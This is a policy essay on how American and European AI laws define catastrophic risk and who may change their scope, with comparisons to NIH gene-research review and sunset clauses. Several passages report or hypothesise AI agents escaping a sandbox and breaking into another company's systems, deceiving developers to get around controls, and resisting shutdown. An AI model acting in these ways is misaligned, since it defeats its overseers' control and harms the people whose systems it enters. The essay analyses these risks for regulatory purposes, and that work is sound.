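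The numbers were negotiated. An earlier version of SB 53 set the floor at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Another Assembly analysis lists later amendments, including an exemption for lost equity value. The enacted law defines property simply as "tangible or intangible," but the federal bill expressly excludes lost equity value. If a break-in by an AI agent costs a company $50 million to repair and lowers its market value by $5 billion, only the $50 million would count under the federal bill.

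### Systemic risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the much broader term "systemic risk" for general-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities. A risk can qualify because of a model's reach in the European market, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and it doesn't list things the model must do.

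A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, made this more specific in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. American definitions also cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems escaping control, though the state laws and the federal bill word these somewhat differently. None of them lists manipulation, which the code defines, roughly, as using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

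The four risks are a minimum, and signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A European reviewer could therefore take up discrimination without new legislation, whereas under the American definitions a legislature would have to add discrimination to the list.

### Five cases

Suppose that a model gives a man help he could not find in public sources, and he grows a pathogen and releases it in a railway station, making 60 people seriously ill. The drafters wrote the American definitions for this kind of case, and all of them seem to cover it, provided that California would call the help expert-level. But the federal bill does not define "serious injury," and if ten of the 60 had only a mild fever, the count would drop to 50, when the bill requires more than 50. If a student with no bad intentions used the same advice and infected her neighbors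 by accident, the word "weapon" would fit badly, even though the model's help was just as dangerous.

If an employer's AI system wrongly rejected 200,000 applicants and each lost $10,000 in pay, the total loss would be $2 billion. The federal and state definitions in the United States would not cover this loss, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit any of the listed crimes or escape anyone's control. The federal bill leaves states free to regulate employers who use AI, including through civil rights law, so another body could act. In Europe, the AI Act has separate rules for hiring systems, and a bias that spread from a general-purpose model to thousands of employers could count as a systemic risk.

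Suppose a model that no human is meaningfully supervising commits 30 separate frauds of $100 million each. The bill lists theft by false pretense, and the total of $3 billion is three times the threshold, but each fraud reaches only a tenth of it. Whether the frauds meet the threshold depends on whether they count as a "single incident," which the bill does not define. A lawyer could argue that they do if the model used the same trick on 30 banks in one night, but probably not if the frauds took a year and the methods varied. Insurers have long had this problem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center went to court over whether two planes made one occurrence or two, and juries gave different answers for different insurers.

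The phrase would not protect the developer completely, because the definition is about risk. A reviewer could argue that a model able to steal $100 million thirty times could foreseeably steal $1 billion once. The item on theft would not apply if a criminal gang had directed the model throughout, because it covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight.

**An escaped agent.** An AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) leaves its test environment, breaks into another company's systems, and does $20,000 of damage. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

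The agent's conduct is on the list as both a cyberattack and an escape, but the damage is a tiny fraction of $1 billion. Whether it shows a catastrophic risk depends on what the agent could foreseeably have done next. Reporting does not depend on the answer, because the bill has a separate category, the "critical safety incident," for events that developers must report within 72 hours. This category includes "loss of control," whether or not anyone suffers harm. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A Californian developer would have to report this break-in only if it met another test, for instance if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

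*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, argues that under the federal text, any model that breaks out of its sandbox (an isolated test environment) triggers a report. The commentary supports this and asks Congress to define "loss of control" to make this reading certain. Without a definition, the term could also be read too broadly, to cover an agent that keeps running for a minute after a user tells it to stop. The exception for tests designed to bring out bad behavior applies to deception but not to loss of control, so a laboratory might have to report a loss of control that its own test was designed to provoke. Over-reporting would at least not stop anyone's work.

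If a model persuaded millions of people to believe something false and 60 people died in the riot that followed, the deaths would exceed the threshold of 50. But persuasion is not on any of the American lists, and inciting a crowd is not the same as murder or assault. The federal definition would probably not apply. The European code would require the developer to assess this risk beforehand, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks it specifies.

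There is a good reason for the American bill to leave out manipulation. To judge whether a model manipulates people, a reviewer has to judge what the model tells them, which comes close to deciding which opinions are acceptable. The same risk of a political veto makes persuasion a poor subject for research review. The omission would be harder to defend if a model deceived people on its own initiative, although the bill would cover some of that deception as fraud.

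### What a narrow definition misses

Lists of catastrophic risks go out of date, as a recent Senate proposal shows. In April 2024 a group of senators proposed federal licensing for frontier models, in a document archived as AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). The evaluation before release "would only consider" safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, which left out loss of control. Two years later, every American text in the table includes a model's escape, and agents have actually escaped. The senators had expected new risks to emerge, since their plan also told the oversight body to report them to Congress.

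Another possible catastrophic risk is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Some members of Congress think it is dangerous enough to prohibit. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of "superintelligence." The bill defines superintelligence partly by a system's abilities, such as accelerating AI research or continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down. Those abilities are easier to test before a disaster than the probability that a system will cause 51 deaths. But the ability to speed up AI research is also useful, so this type of definition covers a lot of ordinary work.

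The list also leaves out accidents. Suppose a model running a chemical plant without human supervision misreads a sensor and releases gas that kills 60 neighbors. The gas is not a weapon, and there was no cyberattack. The model did what its user asked, so it did not evade anyone's control. That leaves murder or assault, and a plain mistake by a person is neither. An official who wanted to include the accident would have to argue about what the model intended. This seems a more serious defect than leaving out hiring, because most voters would surely count mass death from an unsupervised machine as an AI catastrophe.

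Other critics care less about new disasters than about present harms. People are losing jobs, privacy and money to AI systems now, while Baker Botts notes that recently disclosed incidents at the leading laboratories have involved neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion. A narrow federal law need not prevent other laws from dealing with those harms, but one clause of the FRONTIER Act could, because it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model." This covers every AI model and sets no minimum size of harm, whereas the federal duty to report applies only to frontier models. A state could therefore be unable to require a report that federal law did not require either, unless the state's law protected minors or applied to businesses generally. Critics are right to object to this clause, but Congress could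 narrow it without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

The hardest objection to the "single incident" requirement is that harm can accumulate across incidents. The requirement suits a factory explosion, where one event does all the damage. But millions of people use an AI model at the same time, and every copy has the same flaws. If a model helps with ten attacks that each kill 20 people, 200 people die because of it, yet no attack reaches the threshold. It is therefore more natural to add up the harm from each model than to measure each incident separately.

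Defenders of limiting the definition to single disasters can argue that accumulating harms give warning. Banks, police and legislatures can react after several frauds, whereas a single huge disaster leaves no time to learn. This argument works well for fraud, which victims notice and report, but less well for harms that are hard to trace to a model or that build up faster than legislatures can respond.

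Simply deleting "single incident" would go too far. A model with 100 million users passes $1 billion if it costs each of them just over $10, so the size limit would no longer exclude much. The list of conduct would then be the main limit, and it could probably exclude some cases. A drafter could instead keep the list and count related incidents together, for example all those in which the same model did the same listed thing within a year. The 30 frauds and the ten attacks would then count, and the 200,000 job applicants would still fall to another body. Reviewers would argue about which incidents were related, but they will have to argue about what a single incident is anyway.

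### What a narrow definition gains

Competence, one of the general arguments for harm limits, applies here too, since an expert on pathogens is unlikely to know much about employment discrimination. The argument is weaker than it sounds for this bill, though, because its list of harms already ranges from germs to extortion, and no single profession covers all of them. The bill would let reviewers subcontract specialized parts of an assessment while keeping responsibility for it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for letting licensed experts set technical standards that would become outdated in a statute, while states remain generally free to regulate how people use AI.

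A narrow aim also makes agreement easier. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, sponsors from both parties justify the bill in nearly the same terms, each promising to protect the public from catastrophic risk. The earlier discussion draft also dealt with content moderation, layoffs and much else. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed its restrictions on state law, according to King, and the shorter bill won over some of the draft's critics. This is only weak evidence that the narrower definition persuaded them, because the sponsors had also cut back the restrictions on state law.

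Agreement on the definition has not yet produced a law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill in committee after its July 23 introduction, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors in mid-November. Democrats were then due to take over both chambers in January 2027, when bills that the old Congress has not passed expire. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

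None of the reported changes alters the 50-person threshold, the $1 billion threshold or the single-incident requirement. But auditing recursive self-improvement as such would give reviewers a subject that the definition does not list, and they would not have to show that it could kill more than 50 people. If Congress voted for this, it would be a change of aim rather than mission creep, but reviewers would still start with a wider job than the sponsors first proposed.

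On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. In the same article, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats could align their proposals with a White House framework on children, electricity prices, copyright and censorship. These topics would help win votes, but none concerns catastrophic risk. For now, the definitions with legal force are in state laws. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

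The last argument for a narrow definition is that it leaves less room for mission creep. Mainly because of the FRONTIER Act's figures and closed list, a reviewer could not easily drift into bias, copyright or the tone of a chatbot's answers, as a European reviewer might. Mission creep could still occur through the parts of the definition without figures, especially "material," "loss of control" and the open-ended weighing of benefits, and through the powers that accompany the definition. The Commerce Department could require "any additional information" in incident reports, and its rules for developers' safety plans would have to cover certain subjects "at a minimum," so they could cover others too.

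The senators' 2024 proposal used the word "only," which would have closed more of these openings. The federal bill has no equivalent sentence requiring reviewers to disregard harms outside the definition. Its sponsors would give up little by adding one, since both already describe catastrophic risk as the bill's purpose.

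## Who may change the scope later

Under the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could change the definition of catastrophic risk, but an official in the Commerce Department could change which models the law covers. If only lawmakers can revise a review body's limits, the body may spend years reviewing the wrong things as technology changes. But an agency that can revise the limits on its own reviews can give itself more work, which the limits were meant to prevent.

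The risk of mission creep depends on what the official may change. The amount of computing used to train a model is a proxy for how dangerous the model is, so correcting it if it proves inaccurate doesn't change which harms the body works on. Adding unemployment to the list of harms would give the body a different job.

Four arrangements are common, and they differ most when lawmakers do nothing, as is usual.

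| Who may change the scope | Example | If lawmakers do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the legislature | California's SB 53 | The old text stays |
| The agency proposes and the legislature approves | S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill | The old text stays |
| The agency may only narrow | FRONTIER Act, section 3(f) | The narrower scope takes effect |
| The agency may widen or narrow | The EU AI Act's delegated powers | The change takes effect |

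### A threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the law's thresholds. These are the 10²⁶ computing operations that make a model a frontier model, and the amounts of revenue and AI spending that make a developer "large" or "very large" and bring heavier duties. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

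The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow." Section 3(f) certainly is, since it would let the Under Secretary exempt developers from the law but not bring more developers under it.

There are good reasons to let the computing threshold rise. Maldonado's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces the figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a law meant for a few exceptional systems would soon cover many.

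But the bill's criteria for setting the thresholds can justify lowering them as well as raising them. The Under Secretary must choose the levels that best capture the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to consider that reason but could not lower them.

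Suppose that in 2026 it takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and that better methods cut this to a third each year. By 2027 it would take 10²⁶ operations, and the bill covers only models trained with more than that, so the model would already be outside it. By 2029 it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, a ninth of the threshold. Even if chips became no cheaper, training that cost $150 million in 2026 would cost about $5.6 million in 2029, which a small company could afford. A review in 2029 ought to lower the threshold at least ninefold, but the Under Secretary could only keep it or raise it. These figures are invented, but slower progress would only delay the problem. If the requirement halved each year, the model would fall below the threshold in 2028.

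The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. If this model fell below the line, it would therefore pose no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, whatever it could help people do. Its developer would not have to report incidents to the government, and the Commerce Secretary could not use the bill's emergency power to suspend it.

Developers can also end up below the computing threshold through distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The bill counts the computing for a model's original training together with any later fine-tuning, so it would cover someone who modifies a frontier model. But if a small model is trained from scratch on a frontier model's answers, arguably only the small model's own computing counts. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them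 and adopted California's wording.

Raising the threshold could make matters worse. If the Under Secretary moved it to 10²⁷ in 2029 to release most of those 200 models, the pathogen model would be at one-ninetieth of the new threshold. A later official might not be able to undo the increase. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, which would restore the figure in the statute, but a developer could argue that the repeal was a decrease, and section 3(f) authorizes only increases.

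The sponsors have a reasonable defense for barring officials from lowering the computing threshold. The lowest tier of duties has no minimum revenue, so any cut would reach small companies and perhaps universities. An official who could cut the threshold freely might bring in hundreds of developers whose models are harmless. But Congress could guard against that without forbidding every cut. It could set a floor of, say, 10²⁵ operations, or require the official to show by testing that models below the current threshold can cause one of the harms the bill lists.

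States might be able to fill the gap under Trahan's reworked bill, which would leave stricter state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released an outline on November 19 but not the full text. A state could presumably set a lower computing threshold in its own law, while the Under Secretary still could not lower the national one. Developers would then have to follow changes made by fifty state legislatures as well as by the Under Secretary.

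### Asking the legislature

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, keeps the decision more firmly with Congress. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, limited to seven years, and bar developers from releasing advanced AI systems unless they took part. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

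A joint resolution, like a bill, needs the votes of both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. The Secretary would therefore have little more than a formal right to suggest changes. The bill sets no deadline for a vote and creates no fast-track procedure, so a committee could block a good proposal by not acting on it.

The approval rule changes who benefits from deadlock. In the earlier example of agency drift, an agency could move the strictness of review from 5 to 7 because the president would veto any correction. If the agency needed approval first, the House and Senate would refuse, and strictness would stay at 5.

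S. 2938 also gives the Secretary more freedom over what to propose than the FRONTIER Act gives its Under Secretary. The Secretary could propose replacing the computing threshold with a test of what a system can do. If Congress agreed, the law would cover capable systems trained efficiently enough to fall below the current threshold.

S. 2938 locks only its definition of the systems it covers, and its list of harms is broad from the start. The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents," which include a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." Officials could therefore study layoffs from the first year without asking Congress. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," which most software does at times. With harms this broad, locking the computing threshold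 does little to keep the program focused on catastrophes.

California leaves changes to its legislature, but SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend them. Each year, the department must assess whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the technology. The first assessment is due by January 1, 2027. The definition of catastrophic risk is not on that list, so the review addresses which models and developers the law covers but not the law's purpose.

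Maldonado contrasts the EU's power to amend its thresholds with SB 53, which "requires only annual reassessment." The legislature can ignore the department's recommendations, but they would show lawmakers when a threshold had failed, and a state legislature can move quickly when it wants to. New York amended the RAISE Act months before it was due to take effect. Those amendments removed the coverage of distilled models, however, so quick changes can damage a scope as well as fix it.

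British ministers used a faster form of legislative approval to add research purposes to the embryo law in 2001. Each House only had to vote yes or no on one set of regulations.

### Delegated powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change some parts of the law through "delegated acts." After the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. If neither objects, the change becomes law. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes. That power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

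Congress could not copy the right to object. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber cancel an executive decision, because Congress can change legal rights only by passing a measure and sending it to the president. Congress can overturn an agency's rule by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution and will usually support a rule from his own administration. In the United States, a power to widen the scope subject to later objection would therefore be much harder to control than in Europe, so the Senate bill's requirement of prior approval makes more sense.

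The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the advanced capabilities that create systemic risk, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission raise or lower that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable as those. The pathogen model of 2029, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, would still be just above the EU's threshold, so the presumption would cover it. After another year's progress, a model with the same ability would fall below the threshold, and the Commission would have to designate it or lower the threshold to cover it.

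Even this arrangement has a flaw that the FRONTIER Act's fixed number avoids. The EU measures advanced capabilities against those of the most advanced models, and Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a similarly "dynamic" definition. A moving definition keeps the group of regulated models small, but it could stop covering a model that can help somebody make a weapon simply because a rival has released a better one. Maldonado also wants the definition to rest on capabilities relevant to the risks, which is the sounder half of the proposal for a body concerned with catastrophes.

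The Commission's other important power is over the list of high-risk uses of AI in Annex III of the Act. The list has eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and names particular uses within each. The Commission may add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It could perhaps add car insurance pricing to the area that already covers life and health insurance, but not a companion chatbot, which fits none of the areas. Adding a ninth area would need ordinary legislation.

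This is a useful way to divide the power, since lawmakers choose the subjects and officials fill in the details. But a new use arguably needs only to match the risk of the least risky one already on the list, so a weak addition makes the next one easier to justify. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses significant risks and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. Almost any removal reduces protection a little, so a strict reading would allow very few. The European list is therefore easier to expand than to shorten, while section 3(f) of the American bill works the other way.

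### Forty-five years of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

These AI provisions are too new to have a record. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has the longest record of any research reviewer whose scope officials could both widen and narrow. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to put off certain experiments because bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. The group also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and the NIH did so that October.

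The NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that banned some experiments, such as cloning the genes for the most potent toxins, and assigned the rest to laboratories with different levels of containment. A committee advised the NIH director, who made the decisions. Researchers had to follow the rules because their institutions could lose NIH money for violations, as they could under the rules on review boards for human subjects.

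Researchers then found that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* most of them used survived poorly in the human gut. In one experiment, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into such bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH revised the guidelines at the end of 1978 to exempt several classes of experiment, and the director could exempt more after taking the committee's advice and inviting public comment. After further revisions, most laboratory work by the early 1980s was exempt or needed only the attention of a local safety committee.

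In 1981 two of the committee's members, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee chose instead to keep them compulsory and relax their contents.

As its laboratory work shrank, the committee took up human gene therapy. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with genetically altered bone marrow cells without his university's approval. That summer Protestant, Jewish and Catholic leaders wrote to President Carter about the dangers of genetic engineering. A presidential commission on bioethics suggested in 1982 that the committee might take a wider role, and the committee soon formed a group to consider gene therapy. It published a list of questions for researchers in 1985. The first approved gene therapy trial began in 1990, on a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder, after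 the committee had reviewed it in public and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed it as well.

The double review became hard to defend as trials multiplied. The FDA already had legal power over experimental treatments, and patients with AIDS and cancer did not want to wait for a second approval. In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee. After objections he kept a smaller one, but in 1997 the NIH gave up its power to approve trials. The committee would still discuss novel trials in public, but the FDA would decide whether trials could go ahead.

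In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee had reviewed the trial in 1995, while the NIH still approved such studies, so his death does not show that ending that approval was a mistake. His death led the NIH to discover that researchers had failed to report hundreds of serious adverse events. The agency then tightened its rules on reporting and on public review of novel trials, which gave the committee back some of its work but not its veto. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended that the committee examine individual trials only in exceptional cases. The NIH ended those reviews in 2019 and turned the committee into one that advises on emerging biotechnologies in general.

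The NIH could shrink its review of recombinant DNA research partly because it never needed a vote in Congress. Several bills in 1977 and 1978 would have written controls on this research into law. If one had passed with the early containment rules in it, each relaxation might have needed another Act. Because none passed, the NIH director could relax the rules by publishing a proposal, taking comments and signing the change.

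The people who decided also had reason to want less review. Many members were biologists who used the technique or had colleagues who did, and the NIH paid for research that the rules delayed. This conflict of interest offset the usual fear of approving something that goes wrong, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the relaxation continued after the government added more members from outside the laboratory sciences in 1978.

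Above all, the evidence was easy to get and fairly clear. Researchers could test the feared event in mice, and thousands of ordinary experiments passed without an outbreak. A clean record alone would have proved less. After 10,000 experiments without an accident, we can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of an accident is below about 3 in 10,000 per experiment, assuming that the experiments are alike and independent. That is reassuring about minor accidents but not about a pandemic. Similarly, ten years without a catastrophe would be weak grounds for an AI review body to exempt a class of models. Testing whether the models can do the dangerous thing at all would be closer to the mouse experiment.

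The committee moved into gene therapy because the guidelines defined their subject by technique. Gene therapy used recombinant DNA, so it fell within the committee's field without anyone adding a new activity to the list, even though the danger had changed from escaping bacteria to harm to a patient who had agreed to treatment. The committee also had members who understood genetics, usually met in public, and had less laboratory work to review, while the FDA kept much of its review confidential to protect trade secrets.

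Many people welcomed the committee's new role, and open discussion of the first trials was probably worth some delay. The new role was still mission creep by the standard of the committee's founding purpose, because a presidential commission had suggested it and Congress had not voted for it. The NIH could amend the guidelines, which let the committee stop reviewing work that proved harmless but did not keep it from taking on new work. If a rule had limited the committee to harm from escaped organisms, the NIH would have had to change the committee's purpose openly before the committee could review any patient's treatment.

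## Sunset clauses and mandatory reauthorization

A sunset clause ends a body, a power or a rule on a set date unless lawmakers vote to renew it. That vote is called reauthorization, and expiry without one is called a lapse. Officials therefore don't choose the timing, as NIH officials did when they stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials. American legislatures have written end dates into laws on agencies since the 1970s, so this tool has a much longer record than the scope rules in the AI bills.

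### Four devices

People use "sunset" loosely for four devices, which have very different effects when lawmakers miss the date.

| Device | What ends on the date | If lawmakers do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring body | The agency itself | It closes | Most Texas state agencies |
| Expiring power | One legal authority | The agency stays open without it | Section 702, a US surveillance power |
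| Expiring budget authorization | Guidance on how much to spend | Congress can keep paying | US veterans' medical care |
| Compulsory review | Nothing | The body carries on | California's yearly assessment under SB 53 |

Sunset clauses can end restrictions as well as agency powers. A Congressional Research Service report on health programs counts temporary moratoriums and delayed rules among expiring provisions. When a moratorium expires, whoever it restrained can act again. An end date can therefore free a regulator to act as well as restrict it.

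A program can continue after its budget authorization expires. Suppose Congress creates an office to test AI models. One provision gives the office its duties, and another authorizes $100 million a year for three years. Neither provision supplies the money, which Congress must appropriate separately. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) describes such authorizations as guidance to the committees that write the appropriations. When the three years end, the office still has its duties, and Congress can keep funding it. House and Senate rules may restrict spending without a current authorization, but both chambers have often waived them.

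### What an end date changes

An end date shifts the burden of getting a bill through both chambers and past the president from the people who want to shrink a body to the people who want to keep it. The European Commission's delegated powers renew automatically, so those who want to end them have to act.

In the earlier example of agency drift, the president, who wanted a strictness of 8, protected an agency that had moved from 5 to 7 against a House that wanted 3 and a Senate that wanted 5. Suppose the agency's powers end this year, and a lapse would mean no review at all, a strictness of 0. The House's preferred strictness of 3 is four points from 7 but only three from 0, so the House will refuse to renew the agency at 7 but would accept anything below 6. The president would much rather sign a renewal at 5 than get 0, so his veto no longer protects the agency's drift.

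But if the House can make a final offer, it can get 3 instead of 5, because the Senate and the president both prefer 3 to nothing. That is weaker review than the original lawmakers agreed on. An end date corrects agency drift by reopening the whole bargain, which exposes the law to what Horn and Shepsle called coalitional drift.

The second argument for end dates is that they make lawmakers review a body's record. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) made this case for Section 702 two months before it was due to expire, calling the date an opportunity for Congress to take an active part in oversight. The quality of that review depends on who collects the record and what lawmakers have time to read.

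The main objection to mandatory renewal is that the deadline gives bargaining power to anyone whose vote the bill needs, and they can ask for things unrelated to the oversight body. The law professor Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that temporary tax breaks let legislators extract support from the same beneficiaries at each renewal. A proposal that could not pass on its own may also pass as part of a renewal bill that legislators don't want to see fail.

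In 2017, for example, the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was due to expire. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, used the extension bill as leverage for a law restricting which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The dispute had little to do with the board's record. The governor called a special session, in which lawmakers extended the board, and the bathroom bill failed.

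### The state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause, and Texas followed in 1977. By the early 1980s about 36 states had one. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed them in 1990, roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and seldom closed a sizable agency.

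Texas kept its sunset law and has used it more seriously than most states. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own staff, reviews most agencies about every 12 years. The agency then closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Since 1977 Texas has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more, though most agencies survive review.

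These counts show whether agencies exist, but they are only weak evidence of what government does. In 2005, for example, Texas closed its separate bodies for barbers and cosmetologists and moved their work to a general licensing department, but people still needed a license to cut hair for a living. A merger may save money on offices and executives while leaving the same activities under review.

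Studies of the effects of sunset laws are hard to interpret because many states adopted them within a few years of one another, when voters across the country were also demanding lower taxes. Either could have caused a later fall in spending. Kearney found that the reviews did more to change how agencies worked than to end them. These improvements count in favor of the reviews, though legislators might have gotten them without threatening closure. The threat probably helped, since an agency that expects to survive has less reason to cooperate.

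The review criterion in the Texas law that is most useful for controlling mission creep directs the commission's staff to identify any activities an agency carries out beyond those its statute grants, the authority for them, and how much they are needed. The staff also consider whether the agency duplicates another's work and whether less restrictive rules would be enough. An end date alone would let legislators continue an agency without considering any of this.

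This works partly because the staff who write the report do not work for the agency. But with a review only every 12 years, an agency could spend a decade on work outside its statute before anyone had to ask about it.

### Programs that outlive their budget authorization

Congress routinely lets budget authorizations expire without renewing them on time. The Congressional Budget Office identified 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. It linked 512 of them to $494 billion in appropriations for 2026. Another 308 were due to expire before the end of that fiscal year.

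The Congressional Budget Office (2020) estimated that 1,046 authorizations had expired before fiscal year 2020, and the number rose by 38 percent in six years. Funding has not followed the same pattern. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* reported $516 billion for 491 expired authorizations, slightly more money than in 2026. One law can contain several authorizations, so these counts do not show how many programs are running past their expiration dates. The office also warns that it may have missed some of the funding.

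Veterans' medical care is the standard example of spending that continues after its authorization expires. The last authorization that set specific sums for it ran out in 1998, and Congress has funded the care every year since because nobody wants veterans to lose it over a committee's delay. When spending can continue without reauthorization, legislators have little reason to hold a difficult vote, and the deadline passes without the review it was meant to force.

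Congress still votes on funding each year, and a committee that dislikes an agency's new activities can cut its budget or forbid it to spend on them. This is a real check on scope, but the expired authorization adds almost nothing to it.

### The 2024 renewal of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has had to renew repeatedly, is a useful test of whether an end date limits a power's scope. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the compelled help of American companies. A special court approves the program for up to a year at a time, without a separate order for each target. The program also collects messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search the collection for those messages.

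According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), Congress passed the program's predecessor, the Protect America Act, in August 2007 for 180 days. It expired in February 2008, and Section 702 replaced it that July. Section 702 also had an end date, and every renewal has set a new one. A time limit probably makes a broad power easier to accept, since doubtful legislators can expect another chance to vote on it. They did get that chance, but by then agencies had come to rely on the program.

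Congress has generally changed Section 702 when renewing it, and the April 2024 renewal widened it in several ways. Previously, the government could demand help from telephone companies, providers of electronic communication or remote computing services, and other communication providers with access to the messages. The 2024 law added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. A firm that maintains another company's servers could now have to help, even if it provides no communication service. The law exempts hotels and similar public accommodations, homes, community facilities, and restaurants.

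Congress also added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence and directed the agencies to allow searches for vetting foreigners traveling to the United States. Lawmakers voted for all of this, so it was a change of aim rather than mission creep. But as critics of renewals predict, an end date meant to restrain the program became an occasion to enlarge it.

The same law also permanently banned "abouts" collection, the gathering of messages that merely mention a target. The government could previously restart this collection by notifying Congress. With a few exceptions, the law prohibited FBI searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, and it required the FBI's deputy director to approve searches for politicians and journalists.

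*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, reports that the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a drop of 94 percent, though the number was lower in 2024, at 5,518. The 2024 law wrote the FBI's existing approval procedures into statute, so it can't explain all of the drop. The approaching deadline may explain some of it, because an agency that needs votes has good reason to improve its practices first.

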